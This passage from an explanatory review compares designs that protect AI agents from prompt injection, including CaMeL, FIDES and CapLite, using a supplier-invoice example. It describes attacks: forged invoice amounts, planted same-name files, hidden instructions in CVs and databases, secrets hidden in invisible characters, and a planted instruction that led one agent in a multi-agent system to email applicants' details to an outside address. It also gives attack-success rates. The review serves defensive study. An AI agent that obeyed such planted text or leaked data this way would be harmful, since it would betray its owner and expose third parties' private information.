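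*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents a related system called FIDES. It labels each value as trusted or untrusted and can also record who may read it. If a tool returns something less trusted than what the planning model has read so far, FIDES hides it in a variable. The planning model can send a quarantined model a question about the variable and specify the type of the answer, which constrained decoding enforces.

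FIDES adds the type to the label, so a policy can accept a yes/no answer from an untrusted email but reject a sentence from the same email, because the yes/no answer limits the email's influence to one bit. The planning model could query whether the email contains an unpaid invoice, read the answer and then choose its next step. A CaMeL program can also branch on such an answer, but the privileged model has to write both branches before anything is read.

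### How CapLite would pay the invoice

In CaMeL, the agent's own model writes the program that the interpreter enforces. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) found in *CapLite* that small models often can't write a program that runs. In their system, small models propose actions, but ordinary code makes every permission decision.

The code first sorts the tools by their verbs. If a tool's name and description both start with a word like "get" or "search", the code classes it as read-only. If either starts with a word like "send" or "pay", the code classes it as a write tool, which changes something. CapLite refuses to run a tool that fits neither group. The code also gives each argument of a write tool a role. Free text, dates and times, and choices from a short list each have their own role. Every other argument, such as a payee, amount, file identifier or web address, has authority, meaning that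 it determines whom or what the call affects.

Suppose the company's payment tool takes a payee, an amount, a date and a note. CapLite would handle the owner's request in these steps:

1. A model called the Planner receives only the request and the tool descriptions. It commits to one payment to Harbour Supplies and leaves placeholders for the amount, date and note. Nothing that runs later can add a write or change the order.
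2. The Reader, which can only call read tools, searches the mailbox and opens the invoice. It can adapt its search to what it finds.
3. Code collects possible values for each placeholder from the email. For the amount, it keeps only values that also appear in the owner's request. The Binder, another model, chooses one of the remaining values or reports that none fits.
4. The Composer writes the note.
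5. The Mediator, which is ordinary code, checks that the payee and the amount each exactly match a value in the request. It then runs the payment, and a last model reports the result to the owner.

The values in the request include its numbers, email addresses, account numbers and web addresses, and every run of up to eight words. A match must be exact, so a request containing £100 does not permit a payment of £1.

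If the owner had written "pay Harbour Supplies £480", that payment would go through, and the attacker's account and the £5,000 would both fail the check. But the owner asked only for "this month's invoice", so the amount appears only in the email, and CapLite has to ask the owner to confirm it. CapLite avoids false amounts by not taking amounts from invoices without confirmation, so the owner still has to notice if the confirmation shows £500 instead of £480.

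Matching has a weakness, because the Mediator checks whether a value appears in the request, not what it meant there. Suppose the owner writes "pay this month's invoice from Harbour Supplies, up to £500". If the real invoice is for £480, CapLite asks for confirmation because that amount isn't in the request. But CapLite can pay a forged invoice for £500 without confirmation, because that amount appears in the request as the limit.

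Xu and colleagues considered a more convenient rule for identifiers, which would accept a file's identifier if the file's name matched a phrase in the request. A user could then write "share the budget file" without looking up a code. But an attacker can plant a second file with the same name. Such attacks succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts under this rule and in none of 104 when the identifier itself had to match exactly.

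### Guarantees that follow from the design

Whatever the email contains, CapLite runs only writes from the Planner's list, in the order the Planner gave, and every argument with authority either matches a value in the request or has the user's confirmation. Both properties depend on an honest user, honest tools and correct code. Xu and colleagues tested the code with a separate program that rechecked every call in 25,452 runs and found no violations.

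The guarantee does not cover the text of the note, the date of the payment or the agent's final answer to the owner, so an attacker can still influence them. Xu and colleagues had a language model independently label 79 arguments of write tools. It labelled 17 of them as having authority, although CapLite's rules gave them another role. Nearly all of these were dates and times, so an attacker might get the agent to book a room for the wrong day.

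CaMeL's main property is control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the agent keeping to a plan made only from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. The property follows from CaMeL's design, but according to Nikolaou and colleagues, the original paper acknowledged that it lacked a formal treatment.

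Costa and colleagues do give a formal model. They show that their tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that secret data never flows directly into something an outsider can observe. Explicit secrecy doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent pays a supplier only when a secret file says that a project will continue, the supplier learns about the project from the payment. To prevent such inferences, the agent would have to stop making almost any outside call once it had read a secret, which Costa and colleagues considered too restrictive.

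Jacob and colleagues' argument assumes that a number or a choice from a fixed list can't convey an instruction. This is hard to doubt for a score from 0 to 10, but it is a judgement about how models behave rather than a theorem.

### Attack success and completed tasks

Experiments can show how much useful work an agent still does under these restrictions. In this table, the figures for completed tasks come from runs without attacks, and each pair compares an ordinary agent with a protected one:

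| Design | Test | Models | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted types | Shopping, 500 requests | GPT-4o | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Restricted types | Scheduling, 100 email threads | GPT-4o | 63% → 0% | 90% → 91% |
| Restricted types | Bug fixing, 180 bugs | GPT-5.2 | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 15 open models | 16.7% → 0.1% | 59.4% → 24.9% |
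| CapLite | AgentDojo | 15 open models | 16.7% → 0% | 59.4% → 28.1% |

Jacob and colleagues ran the three tests of restricted types. They used the WebShop benchmark for the shopping test and part of SWE-bench Lite for the bug-fixing test. Xu and colleagues ran both CaMeL and CapLite, mostly on small models. The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings.

Almost no attacks succeeded against any of these designs, but the drop in completed tasks varied widely. Shopping and scheduling had no measurable drop, because a few scores or a list of meeting times give the privileged model nearly everything it needs. Bug fixing succeeded a third less often, because bug reports describe the problem in prose.

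In the FIDES evaluation, AgentDojo counted three attacks as successful, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and discounted all three. They also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A developer doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, and would have to distrust more fields or risk missing one. The tested version also left out constrained decoding, because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for labels and hidden variables, but it provides little evidence about narrow types.

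When FIDES ran with its labels but without its policy checks, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planning model from opening an untrusted variable and then acting on its contents.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, none of 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite, and only 20 succeeded against CaMeL, 17 of them on a single model. CaMeL's bigger problem was that its programs often failed to run, in up to 68 per cent of cases on one model. Xu and colleagues also tested three systems in which the agent's model writes a policy, a plan or a set of constraints for software to enforce. Under attack, these completed 35 to 41 per cent of tasks, compared with CapLite's 29 per cent, but they let through 214 to 676 attacks. ToolFence, which they did not test, also has a model write the permissions.

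To find out how much CapLite's safeguards reduce task completion, Xu and colleagues removed them one at a time on eight of the models. Without the Mediator, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 25.6 to 31.2 per cent. When the Planner could add writes after reading, 53 attacks succeeded and completion rose to 27.7 per cent. An undefended agent completed 47.2 per cent, so neither safeguard alone accounts for most of the loss. In 43 per cent of CapLite's failures on ordinary tasks, the Planner had committed to the wrong writes or left one out.

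Better models may reduce the number of tasks that agents fail to complete because of these defences, but the evidence is mixed. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model and no policy checks, FIDES completed only 6.3 per cent fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. CapLite improved much less. On Qwen3.6-35B, the strongest model in its test, it completed 42.3 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 90.7 per cent for the undefended agent. This is probably because CapLite's plans are fixed lists, which can't repeat a step for each of several invoices or choose a step based on an invoice's contents, however good the model is. CaMeL's programs can do both, and on Gemma-4-12B, which writes such programs reliably, CaMeL completed 53.6 per cent of ordinary tasks and CapLite 41.2 per cent. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026.

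### When the plan depends on the text

An agent can't plan many tasks without reading something first, such as when its owner writes "do what the accountant's letter says". In AgentDojo's banking setting, several tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of them. Costa and colleagues regard these failures as intended. That is a fair position on security, since an attacker would want to alter a file that can direct payments, but the owner still has to handle the letter themselves.

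How often this happens depends on the kind of task. Costa and colleagues judged that the choice of actions depended on the data in 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but in only 5 per cent of its workspace tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues likewise expect that an assistant for email and calendars can nearly always choose its actions from the user's request alone. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that plans fixed in advance are less suitable for programming agents, which have to keep inspecting results and revising their approach.

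Jacob and colleagues try to solve this by letting through more values of narrow types. Their quarantined model reads a bug report, explores a copy of the code and returns a structured summary. The summary gives the type of bug from a fixed list, the likely size of the repair, and the places to look, each as a file number and a range of lines. A planning model that has not read the report then writes three possible repair plans. A judge that has read the report compares them and returns only the number of the best one. The untrusted report can influence the choice among the three plans, but not their wording. A privileged model then carries out the chosen plan on a clean copy of the code.

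The agent fixed 45 per cent of the bugs this way, without reading any of the reports. Jacob and colleagues describe the resulting code change as safe, but the guarantee is narrower. An attacker could falsely report a fault in the lines that check passwords. Every value in the summary would be valid, yet the agent might weaken a check that was working properly.

### Attacks that only falsify a value

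Designers often reply that a false value isn't prompt injection. Jacob and colleagues leave misleading data out of their threat model because it doesn't change the agent's task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about job applications. Hidden instructions in a CV can raise the applicant's own score, but so can a CV that looks very good, and neither can lower anyone else's score.

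The reply works when the attacker could have told the same lie to a person, since a clerk who trusts a forged invoice for £500 also overpays. But the agent may be easier to fool. If an invoice shows £480, a clerk pays £480, whereas a quarantined model may follow a hidden instruction and report £500. The attacker then doesn't need to forge the visible amount, so someone who later looks at the invoice will find nothing wrong with it.

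A company can reduce this danger by checking the amount against another source. If its purchase order lists £480, ordinary code can compare the two figures and pay only if they match. The most an attacker can then gain is payment of the correct sum before the supplier has delivered the goods. This check doesn't help when nobody agreed a price beforehand.

### The work of writing policies

Somebody has to decide that payees must come from the supplier records and amounts from purchase orders. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper, which acknowledges that users must write and maintain security policies. They also have to approve cases the policies don't cover. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds such policies hard to think through.

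Narrow types need design work too. Jacob and colleagues tested their format for summarizing bugs extensively before they settled on it, and used a separate set of 52 bugs for development. Each new kind of task needs its own format, much as each new web service needed its own schemas in MITRE's guard.

CapLite avoids most of this effort because it derives the roles from the tools' existing descriptions. Its rules for telling read tools from write tools matched independent labels for all 74 of AgentDojo's tools. But because the rules are written to suit every company, they can't include requirements specific to one, such as that Harbour Supplies should never receive more than £2,000 a month. The company would still have to put that limit in the payment tool.

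### Deleting a note or carrying it unread

The note about the next delivery doesn't fit any narrow type. The agent could delete it, much as Radiant Mercury's design deletes remarks, or carry it to the owner in a variable that the privileged model never reads. Willison's original example takes the second approach. The quarantined model summarises an email, and the controller displays the summary to the user without showing it to the privileged model.

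The privileged model can handle tasks such as summarising by passing text along without reading it. This works because the risk is that the model will obey the text, and it can't obey text it hasn't read. A guard that sends reports from a high classification level to a lower one can't use this method, because the recipient would still read any secrets in them.

The protection fails if somebody reads the note and believes false information in it, such as new bank details for Harbour Supplies. Willison also warned that a manipulated model's output could persuade a user to copy private data, disguised as a meaningless code, into an attacker's website.

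A carried note can also leak secrets. If the quarantined model reads the company's private emails along with the attacker's, it can hide private data in a reply to the supplier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention hiding it in invisible characters, which even a careful person would miss. FIDES can block such a reply if its labels record who may read each email, because the reply inherits the restrictions on everything the quarantined model read.

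Another agent may also read the note. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. One agent fetched the data, and a coordinating agent had it summarised and put the summary into its request to a third agent. No privileged model had seen the text up to that point. But the third agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

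They fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for trusted instructions and one for untrusted values that the receiving agent's privileged model can't read. In tests of five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and never with the two channels. The two channels reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly for the strongest models tested.

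The company can therefore show the delivery note to the owner, clearly marked as the supplier's words. It should delete the note from messages to outsiders and from requests to any agent that has no separate channel for untrusted text.
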